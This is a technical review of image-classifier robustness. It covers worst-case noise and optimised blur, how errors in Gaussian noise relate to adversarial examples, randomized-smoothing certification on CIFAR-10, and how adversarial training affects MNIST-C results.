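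The results for the other attacks suggest that the noise was added after the attack. The same network is 78.65% accurate on clean images, yet the paper reports 81% under Carlini-Wagner and 83% under DeepFool. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a proper attack cannot raise accuracy on the same test set. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, so random noise can easily move the image back to the correct side. The Carlini-Wagner attack was also weak, with 10 optimisation steps, whereas Khan and colleagues used 1,000 for each value of *c*.

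## Noise and blur chosen to cause errors

Noise and blur become attacks when their settings are chosen to make a given classifier err, rather than at random. With motion blur, for example, an attacker can try many angles and keep one that changes the predicted label. The result still looks like an ordinary blurred photograph, although the change can be much larger than the usual L-infinity or L2 limits allow.

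### A worst case over settings

Let $c_\phi$ be a corruption with settings φ, such as the angle and spread of a blur, and let Φ be the range of settings open to the attacker:

$$\text{worst-case corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathbf{1}\{f(c_\phi(x)) = y\}\Big]$$

This formula takes the minimum over the settings for each image, whereas corruption robustness averages over them. Adversarial robustness also takes a minimum, but over every perturbation within a norm limit, whether or not it resembles noise or blur. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) defines the equivalent error rate for any transformation of limited size.

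If a classifier labels an image correctly at 90 of the 91 whole-degree blur angles from −45 to 45, the image contributes 0.99 to the average accuracy and 0 to the worst-case accuracy.

Motion blur has so few settings that a tester can try them all. 91 angles and five severities give 455 versions of each image. A PGD step takes roughly as long as classifying three images, because it computes the output and then the gradient, which takes about twice as long as the output. The full search therefore takes about as long as 150 PGD steps. Clarysse and colleagues search exhaustively over blur kernel sizes in their tests.

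Gaussian noise has no useful worst case, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every pattern, including one that turns an image of a cat into an image of a truck. Taking the worst of many random draws doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on the number of draws. An image that the classifier gets right on 99% of draws has only a 37% chance of being classified correctly on all of 100 draws. Researchers have instead searched for the worst case over other properties of the noise, such as its position in the image or the correlations between pixels.

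### Choosing where the noise goes

*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses where to add noise to an image. The program divides a CIFAR-10 image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and measures how adding noise to each patch, or removing noise it added earlier, changes the probability of the correct class. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then decides how many patches to add noise to and how many to clear. Its reward is the drop in that probability per unit of added L2 norm. The program repeats this process until the predicted label changes or it reaches a step limit. It needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

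They made noisy images against three ordinary networks, aiming for an average L2 norm within 25% of each CIFAR-10-C severity. They then tested networks from RobustBench on these images. The table gives some of the results for noise placed to fool a ResNet-50:

| Network | Original images | Random noise, CIFAR-10-C | Placed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 47% | 36% |
| Gaussian noise on half the training images | 95% | 93% | 64% |
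| PRIME (training on random simple transformations) | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| CARD-Deck (LRR) | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 | 94% | 85% | 64% |

The network trained with Gaussian augmentation is slightly better than PRIME on random noise but 20 points worse on placed noise. PRIME also leads by 13 and 15 points on the noise made against the other two networks. A high Gaussian noise score can therefore depend on the noise being spread evenly over the image, as it was in training.

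The search may explain only part of the lower accuracy. Noise confined to some patches has to be stronger there to reach the same L2 norm, so it might cause more errors even if the patches were placed at random. The tables have no results for randomly placed patches. These images are also not the worst case for the networks in the table, because the program never attacked those networks. The ResNet-50 it did attack scores 0%, so attacking the other networks directly would probably lower their scores too.

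Sarkar and colleagues write that noise made against VGG-16, one of the three networks, did not transfer to others. This is hard to reconcile with their tables, where that noise lowers the accuracy of all five networks above more than the noise made against ResNet-50 does.

Their results for Gaussian blur are also odd, because the ordinary network classifies only 81% of the unblurred images correctly, compared with 97% in the noise test. The program uses only images that the attacked network classifies correctly, which should be easier than average. Perhaps it kept mainly images that a little blur could cause to be misclassified. Whatever the reason, the blur scores do not describe the whole test set.

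### One noise distribution for every image

Mu and Gilmer intended their "pessimal noise" for MNIST as a stand-in for the worst corruption that an attacker could choose without seeing the image. They draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution and repeat it in a two-by-two pattern across the digit. To find the distribution's covariance matrix, which sets the strength of the noise at each pixel and the correlations between pixels, they take gradient steps that raise the training loss of their plain convolutional network. They then freeze the matrix and draw new noise for each test image.

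The search chooses one distribution for the whole dataset, which makes it a weaker attack than a separate search for each image. For any network other than the one used in the search, the frozen noise is just another fixed corruption. Mu and Gilmer publish accuracies only for their 15 main corruptions, so they don't report how much harder pessimal noise is than ordinary Gaussian noise.

Rusak and colleagues compared learned noise with Gaussian and uniform noise on ImageNet. The learned noise distribution, which treats every pixel independently, fooled the classifier at a smaller median L2 norm than either of the others.

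### Optimised motion blur

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, use gradients to search for a damaging motion blur. Their attack works as follows:

1. A separate network finds the main object in the picture.
2. The attack moves the object and the background along two straight paths, in up to 15 small steps.
3. It forms a weighted average of the shifted copies, with one set of weights for the object and one for the background.
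4. It adjusts the paths and the weights to raise the classifier's loss, for up to ten rounds.

They also tried a version with separate weights for each pixel, which is stronger but looks more like noise than blur. The table shows how often each change fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and how often the same images fooled a version of it defended against attacks:

| Change to the image | Fools Inception-v3 | Fools the defended version |
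|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 23.6% |
| Optimised motion blur | 65.6% | 46.6% |
| Separate weights for each pixel | 89.2% | 69.8% |
| FGSM | 79.6% | 15.6% |
| MI-FGSM (iterated FGSM with momentum) | 97.8% | 20.5% |

FGSM fools the network it attacks more often than the optimised motion blur does, but it fools the defended network much less often. A defence against small additive changes gives less protection against blur.

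Much of the blur's strength comes from its unequal weights. When Guo and colleagues optimised only the paths and kept the weights equal, as in steady motion, the success rate was 36.4%, compared with 65.3% for the full attack in the same experiment. A steadily moving camera would therefore not produce the most damaging blurs.

They also tested blur from real movement, with equal weights and the same path for object and background. In a driving simulator with 70 cars, moving the camera along the computed path fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time. The same blurred pictures fooled three other networks only 10% to 15% of the time, while the digitally optimised blur fooled them 83% to 90% of the time. A test with a hand-held phone produced only a handful of misclassified photographs. On MNIST, they attacked one small network, and the attack succeeded more often when they allowed longer movements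 and used more weights.

Training on the optimised images seems to help against ordinary blur. Adding 200,000 of them to ImageNet's training set reduced another network's error on ImageNet-C motion blur from 73.0% to 53.2%. The experiment did not include a comparison with adding 200,000 randomly blurred images, so the gain may come from training on blurred images of any kind.

Training on the worst blur can also increase the error under attack when there are few training images. Clarysse and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which two classes differ in only one number and all the other numbers are random. The attack shifts the informative number towards the other class, which narrows the gap between the classes during adversarial training. If there are fewer training images than numbers per image, accidental differences in the random numbers also separate the classes. The classifier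 relies more on these differences when the gap is narrower, which increases its error under attack. Blurring an object similarly reduces the information about its class. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, which used small black masks instead of blur, adversarial training increased the error under attack on small subsets of the data and reduced it on large ones.

### Learning a set of plausible corruptions

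Motion blur has a formula with a few settings, but many real changes do not. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set of allowed changes from examples instead. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model, on pairs of original and corrupted images. An encoder summarises the difference between the two in a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder *g* rebuilds the corrupted image from *z* and the original. In simplified form, the learned set is

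$$S(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

PGD can then search over *z* instead of pixel values. Here ε limits the size of *z*, so it isn't comparable with an ε that limits changes to pixels. Some values of *z* can also produce mixtures of corruptions, such as an image partway between foggy and out of focus.

For CIFAR-10, they used the 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. They left out its three kinds of noise because these resemble the unstructured changes that norm limits already cover. Noise would probably also have been hard for the decoder to produce, since a short list of numbers cannot describe thousands of independent pixel changes. When they tried to learn random L-infinity perturbations on MNIST, they had to adjust the training objective to get reasonable samples.

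They tested several training methods on both average and worst-case corruption. The limits of 3.9 and 10.2 are the 50th and 75th percentiles of the size of *z* for real corrupted images:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Average over the 12 corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the 12 corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
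| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, on L-infinity attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Training directly on the corruptions almost matches adversarial training in average accuracy but is 38 points worse at the larger limit, ε = 10.2. (Wong and Kolter compare 66% with 17.8% at ε = 3.9, but 17.8% is the result at ε = 10.2. The correct gap at 3.9 is 29 points.) Training on random samples from the learned set provides much of the benefit without any attack.

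They also certify some predictions by proving that no *z* within a given distance changes the label. Their method, randomised smoothing, classifies many versions of the image generated with random Gaussian values of *z* and takes the most common label. The distance that the proof covers grows with the size of the majority. With 10,000 samples per image and a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, their best network has a certified accuracy of 39.4% at ε = 3.9 and 0% at ε = 10.2. The proof covers only images that the decoder can produce, so a real blurred photograph that the decoder reproduces imperfectly may still cause an error.

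### Training against one attack and meeting another

A network that resists one searched change may still fail on the next. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against one attack and tested them on 12. Among these were StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, ReColor, which changes the colours, and an attack that adds optimised snow:

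| Accuracy under | Trained on L2 attacks | Trained on L-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Random noise improved some of this transfer. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for how much Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 in the image changes the network's raw scores. In the L2-trained network, this raised accuracy under ReColor from 33.7% to 58.3% and under StAdv from 0.8% to 16.5%. Clean accuracy fell by about four points, and accuracy under snow barely changed.

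Training a network on a new attack can make it less robust to earlier ones. In another experiment, ten extra epochs (passes through the training data) on StAdv reduced an L2-trained network's accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Ten more on L-infinity attacks then reduced its accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. Penalising the largest change in the network's scores under attack from the start limited these losses to about 8 and 14 percentage points. None of the 12 attacks is a motion blur, so these results do not show how well resistance to optimised blur would survive further training.

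### Cost and comparability

Training against image changes found by search takes a long time. Wong and Kolter needed 22 hours on one graphics card to train their generative model and 28 more for adversarial training. Dai and colleagues spent 61 hours training on the worst of four attacks for each image, compared with 13 hours when they picked one attack at random for each batch. The slower method reached 37.4% accuracy against the worst of the four, and the faster one reached 30.8%. Testing alone takes less computation. Sarkar and colleagues' search used an average of 166 queries per ImageNet image for noise and 201 for blur.

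Few papers compare methods this way. Computing time cannot be the only reason, since an exhaustive search over blur angles is feasible. The bigger obstacle is that the worst settings differ between networks, so nobody can publish one set of worst-case images for everyone to use. Each tester has to repeat the search, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. Mu and Gilmer give reproducibility as an advantage of fixed corruptions, because later work keeps refuting reported adversarial robustness.

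Researchers also have not agreed on a range of settings to search. Guo and colleagues allow movements of up to 40% of the image size, Wong and Kolter limit a list of learned numbers, and Sarkar and colleagues match the L2 norms of CIFAR-10-C, so their scores cannot be compared.

Fixed test sets therefore remain the usual choice. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), for example, takes its Gaussian noise and motion blur from the CIFAR-10-C files. It adds six corruptions of its own, such as patches that hide part of the image. It sets their strengths using measures of image similarity before testing any model, so the classifiers' errors could not influence the choice.

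## The link between errors in Gaussian noise and adversarial examples

A classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise also helps estimate its vulnerability to adversarial examples. If the classifier mislabels even a small share of the noisy copies of an image, there is usually a misclassified image much closer to the clean one than any of those copies. Ford and colleagues compared real networks with a simple formula for the distance to the nearest error. Almost the same formula can turn accuracy in noise into a proof of robustness.

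### A flat decision boundary

Suppose a correctly classified image lies at L2 distance *a* from a flat decision boundary, and the classifier is wrong about everything on the far side. Gaussian noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the part of the movement at right angles to the boundary can carry it across. That part is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, and the squares of the weights sum to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation σ. The share μ (mu) of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore

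$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far.

The L2 norm of the noise grows with the number of pixels, although that number does not appear in the formula. In three dimensions, typical noise with σ = 0.1 has a norm of only 0.17, less than the distance to the error. In 3,072 dimensions the norm is 5.54, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary and does not bring the image closer to the error.

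The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.31. For the distance to reach 0.5, the L2 limit on RobustBench, the classifier could mislabel only about 3 in 10 million noisy copies. One noisy copy of each test image is too few to measure a rate that low.

The formula also applies to one image at a time. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of a noisy test set, it may err on 1% of the noisy copies of every image, or on every copy of 1% of the images. Ford and colleagues measured how errors were distributed across images for a CIFAR-10 network tested on noise with σ = 0.1. Although the network had been trained on the same noise, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the decision boundary were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

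### How closely real networks follow the formula

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction by experiment. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image, up to an L2 distance of 1. The formula predicts that this distance is 2.33 times the measured σ.

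Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction, both for ordinary networks and those trained with Gaussian augmentation. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the errors in noise, so explaining them requires no strange property of the boundary. However, their plot shows medians over groups of 50 images, so single images may deviate more from the formula. PGD can also miss the nearest error, which would make the measured distances too large.

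The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues departed most from the prediction, because its errors were farther from the clean images than its accuracy in noise suggested. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error, but Gaussian augmentation had more effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had more effect on distance. Accuracy in noise can therefore understate the benefit of adversarial training.

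For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. A typical noisy copy was 2.22 from the clean image, while PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159. The formula predicts an error at 0.115. (Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so one of their figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.) Both predictions are somewhat shorter than the distance PGD found, but they are far closer to it than the length of the noise is.

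### What holds for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. Any other shape of error region with the same μ leaves the typical noisy copy at least as close to an error. A more general form covers other distances:

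$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{an error lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of the noisy copy}\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of a misclassified image, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. This holds for every classifier, however it was trained. Clipping pixel values to the valid range does not weaken the bound, because it never increases the distance between two images.

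However, the inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. For example, a classifier could be right about every image within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything farther away. Noise with σ = 0.1 exceeds that length 1% of the time, so the error rate is 1%. The nearest error is 5.71 from the clean image, well above the bound of 0.23. But a typical noisy copy, 5.54 from the clean image, is only about 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound.

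Ford and colleagues also measured distances from noisy copies to errors, running PGD for 200 steps on each of 1,000 copies per test image. For the five networks they tested, the noisy images were already nearly as far from errors as the error rates allowed, so any large increase in that distance would require fewer errors in noise.

That is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

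### Randomized smoothing

The argument so far goes from errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, go in the opposite direction and use high accuracy in noise to rule out adversarial examples. They build a new classifier *g* from an existing one, *f*. To label an image, *g* adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs *f* on each and returns the most common label:

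$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \sigma z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

If *f* gives the most common label with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below *R* can change the label that *g* returns:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Since Φ⁻¹(*p*) equals −Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*), this is the flat-boundary formula with 1 − *p* as the error rate. In the proof, an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the leading label with probability *p* before the shift, this probability falls the most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which is why the formulas match. Even for that classifier, the probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than *R*.

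Suppose σ = 0.25 and *f* labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat". Then *R* = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. After the worst possible shift of 0.5, *f* still labels at least 63% of the copies "cat", so the output of *g* does not change.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
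3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for *p*, set so that it is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula in place of *p*. Otherwise, give no certificate.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the limit is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.57. Even if all 100,000 are, the radius can't exceed 0.95 at σ = 0.25. A higher σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

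The guarantee covers *g*, not the original network *f*, which may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1. It also applies only to the label that would get the most votes over infinitely many draws. In practice, *g* takes a limited sample and abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain often with a perturbation slightly smaller than *R*.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the full test set. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares.

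### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that *g* labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Most progress since 2019 has come from making *f* better at classifying noisy images. Cohen and colleagues used Gaussian augmentation. The theorem makes no assumptions about *f*, so later researchers could put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as *f*. The usual denoiser is a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the classifier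 receives images unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that causes errors after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting denoised images.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a single network, without a separate denoiser, to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it to give consistent labels. *CEAR* (2026) combines the votes of five networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ separately for each image. The guarantee fails if an attacker can change σ, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

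| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 83% | 61% | 43% | 32% | best for each radius |
| The same method | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 0.5 throughout |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | best for each radius |
| Sun and colleagues | 70.5% | 57.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | chosen for each image |
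| *CEAR* | 79% | 65% | 51% | 36% | best for each radius |

Rows that take the best σ for each radius combine results from several classifiers, so no single system achieves the whole row. Sun and colleagues report one system for all radii. The 2019 method with σ fixed at 0.5 comes within five points of their system at these four radii, but it certifies no images at a radius of 2.0, where theirs certifies 6.7%.

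Other differences make the rows hard to compare. The 61.4% comes from 500 test images, so its standard error is 2.2 points. *CEAR*'s run of the 2019 method reaches only 38% at radius 0.5, compared with 43% in the original paper, so differences in implementation alone can account for several points. On MNIST, where the digits remain recognisable in much stronger noise, *CEAR* certifies 85% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 25% on CIFAR-10.

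Robustness can also be certified without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose internal features never change by more than the image does, measured in L2 norm. The certified radius can then be calculated directly from the top score's lead over the second-highest, and it holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence. With extra synthetic training images, the largest version has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The best smoothed classifier in the table certifies more images at the larger radius of 0.5, but has lower clean accuracy.

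All these radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. An L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation within that limit, and at radius 1.75 *CEAR* certifies at most 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The certificates do not cover ordinary noise either. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 adds noise with an L2 norm of about 13.9 but proves robustness only within a radius of 0.58.

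### Noise as a check on defences

If a defence moves errors farther from clean images, the classifier should usually make fewer errors on images with Gaussian noise too. Gradient masking brings no such improvement, and it cannot interfere with a noise test because the test needs no gradients.

Ford and colleagues applied this check to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, rounding pixel values to fewer levels, moving pixels around, removing noise, and randomly resizing and padding the image. All had stopped standard attacks by masking gradients. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, while training a network with Gaussian augmentation did. They argue that this simple test would have exposed the gradient masking before publication.

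Passing the Gaussian noise check is much weaker evidence about adversarial robustness than failing it. Suppose a program measures how grainy each image is, then sends grainy images to a network trained on noise and all others to an ordinary network. The program is very accurate on noisy images, but a small adversarial perturbation leaves an image smooth enough to reach the ordinary network, which is as easy to fool as it would be on its own.

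Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images that all had Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, then measured its average loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on images with the noise level used in training. They call this σ-overfitting. Adding noise to only half of each batch reduced it, and their adversarially trained network did not have the problem. A network with σ-overfitting would do best when tested at about the training σ, so a useful test has to cover several noise levels.

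A defence can have poor accuracy in Gaussian noise and still resist the attacks it was designed for. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues does this by applying a threshold to pixel values. Poor accuracy in noise therefore doesn't prove that a defence has failed, but it is a reason to test the defence with stronger attacks.

### Why the argument does not extend to motion blur

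Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the rate at which it crosses a flat decision boundary depends only on σ and the boundary's distance from the clean image. Motion blur at a fixed severity varies only in its angle, so the blurred versions of an image lie along a single curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions. At severity 1, their average distance from the clean image is 2.40. A classifier can classify every point on that curve correctly and still misclassify a point very close to the clean image, in a direction that blur does not produce.

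Errors on blurred images are just as uninformative about small perturbations. An error at severity 1 shows that a misclassified image lies about 2.4 from the clean one, but no formula converts a 1% error rate over blur angles into a much shorter distance. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10-C's motion blur, although its nearest errors were farther from the clean images.

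Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to changes such as blur by adding noise to the parameters of the change instead of the pixels, as in Wong and Kolter's certificates. Such a certificate does not rule out errors from small changes to individual pixels.

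## Robust training tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network harder to attack and more accurate on images with Gaussian noise. On MNIST, it made a network much less accurate on noisy images and lowered average accuracy on MNIST-C. The likely reason is a shortcut that works only because MNIST images are almost purely black and white.

### Six models on MNIST-C

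Mu and Gilmer tested their plain convolutional network against five other models. Three are adversarially trained convolutional networks. One uses Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, and the other two use a design by Wang and Yu, one trained on PGD attacks and the other on perturbations from a second, generator network. The fourth model is a capsule network, which groups neurons into small vectors meant to represent parts of an object. The fifth, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), classifies a digit by reconstructing it.

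| Accuracy (%) | Plain | PGD, Mądry | PGD, Wang and Yu | Generator, Wang and Yu | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, including clean images | 91.21 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 | 77.60 | 82.46 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 | 98.27 | 97.34 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 | 90.58 | 82.45 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 | 85.45 | 97.10 |
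| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 | 19.67 | 98.08 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 | 16.31 | 52.14 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 | 30.30 | 24.39 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 | 78.47 | 62.81 |

The plain network and the three adversarially trained ones have nearly the same accuracy under motion blur and shot noise. Averaged over all corruptions, the adversarially trained networks are less accurate, and impulse noise, brightness and fog account for 66% to 87% of the gap, depending on the network. One adversarially trained network scores 10.36% on brightened digits, about what it would get by giving every image the same label. On the other twelve corruptions, these networks trail by 2 to 5 points on average, though they lead by 13 to 15 points on Canny edges.

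ABS has a very different pattern of errors. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, ABS searches each model's outputs for the closest match, starting from 8,000 random candidates and refining the best with 50 gradient steps. It then picks the digit with the best score, which depends mainly on the squared pixel distance. Scattered noise adds about the same distance for all ten digits, which probably explains why ABS does so well on impulse noise. The stripe corruption inverts a vertical band through the middle of the image, which none of the ten models can generate. ABS is also the least accurate of the six classifiers on motion blur.

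### The effect of the network's design

The networks in that comparison differ in design as well as training, so the gaps may not all come from adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues controlled for design by pairing each of three robust networks with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The means they report leave out the clean images.

| Accuracy (%) | Mean of 15 | Impulse noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Fog |
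|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's design, ordinary training | 86.9 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 50 |
| Mądry's design, L-infinity attacks | 75.6 | 55 | 94 | 27 | 63 |
| Wong's design, ordinary training | 74.3 | 91 | 88 | 34 | 23 |
| Wong's design, trained for provable robustness | 68.6 | 65 | 93 | 11 | 25 |
| Rony's design, ordinary training | 89.8 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 79 |
| Rony's design, L2 attacks | 87.0 | 97 | 94 | 72 | 64 |

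Robust training lowered mean accuracy in all three pairs, by 3 to 11 points. But it raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 63% for Mądry's design, so the drop in fog accuracy in Mu and Gilmer's table may come from the networks' design. Accuracy on motion blur did not change in one pair, rose five points in another and fell three in the last.

A network's design alone can matter more than adversarial training. The ordinarily trained networks in this table have average accuracies between 74.3% and 89.8%, and Mu and Gilmer's plain network averages 90.7% without the clean images. A plain ResNet-18 is much larger but averages only 71.54% in *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (Karatsiolis and Kamilaris, 2025), mostly because it does badly on brightness and fog.

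Low accuracy on impulse noise is the clearest sign of L-infinity training. In these two papers, the networks trained on L-infinity PGD attacks score between 55% and 57% on impulse noise, while ordinary convolutional networks score 91% to 96% and the L2-trained network scores 97%. Low accuracy on brightness is a weaker sign, because the capsule network and Wong's ordinarily trained network also score low on it.

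The exact scores for Mądry's training method are uncertain. Mu and Gilmer report 45% on brightness and 63% on stripe, while Rusak and colleagues report 27% and 40%. The two teams may have tested different trained copies of the model.

### Thresholding

Mu and Gilmer attribute the adversarially trained networks' poor results to thresholding. Because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 can undo most L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. A network that learns such a threshold becomes robust to these changes without learning anything more about the shapes of digits.

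Mądry and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they inspected their network. Its first layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines a small patch of neighbouring pixels. After adversarial training the network used only three of them, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(\alpha x - \beta,\; 0)$$

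where α and β are learned constants. The output is zero for every pixel value *x* below β/α. An attack with limit ε therefore has no effect on any pixel darker than β/α − ε. The first layer in effect passes on three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also reports single-weight filters, as described below, so this was not a quirk of one training run.

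Rounding every pixel to black or white (thresholding) provides a good deal of L-infinity robustness by itself. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on thresholded images and ran many attacks on it and on five other models, three of which appear in the table below. The L0 norm is the number of pixels an attack changes. The last column gives the median number of pixels that salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) had to change to cause an error.

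| | L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0% | 8% | 19% | 44 pixels |
| Plain network, rounded pixels | 64% | 3% | 38% | 44 pixels |
| Mądry's network | 88% | 35% | 0% | 13.5 pixels |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% | 182.5 pixels |

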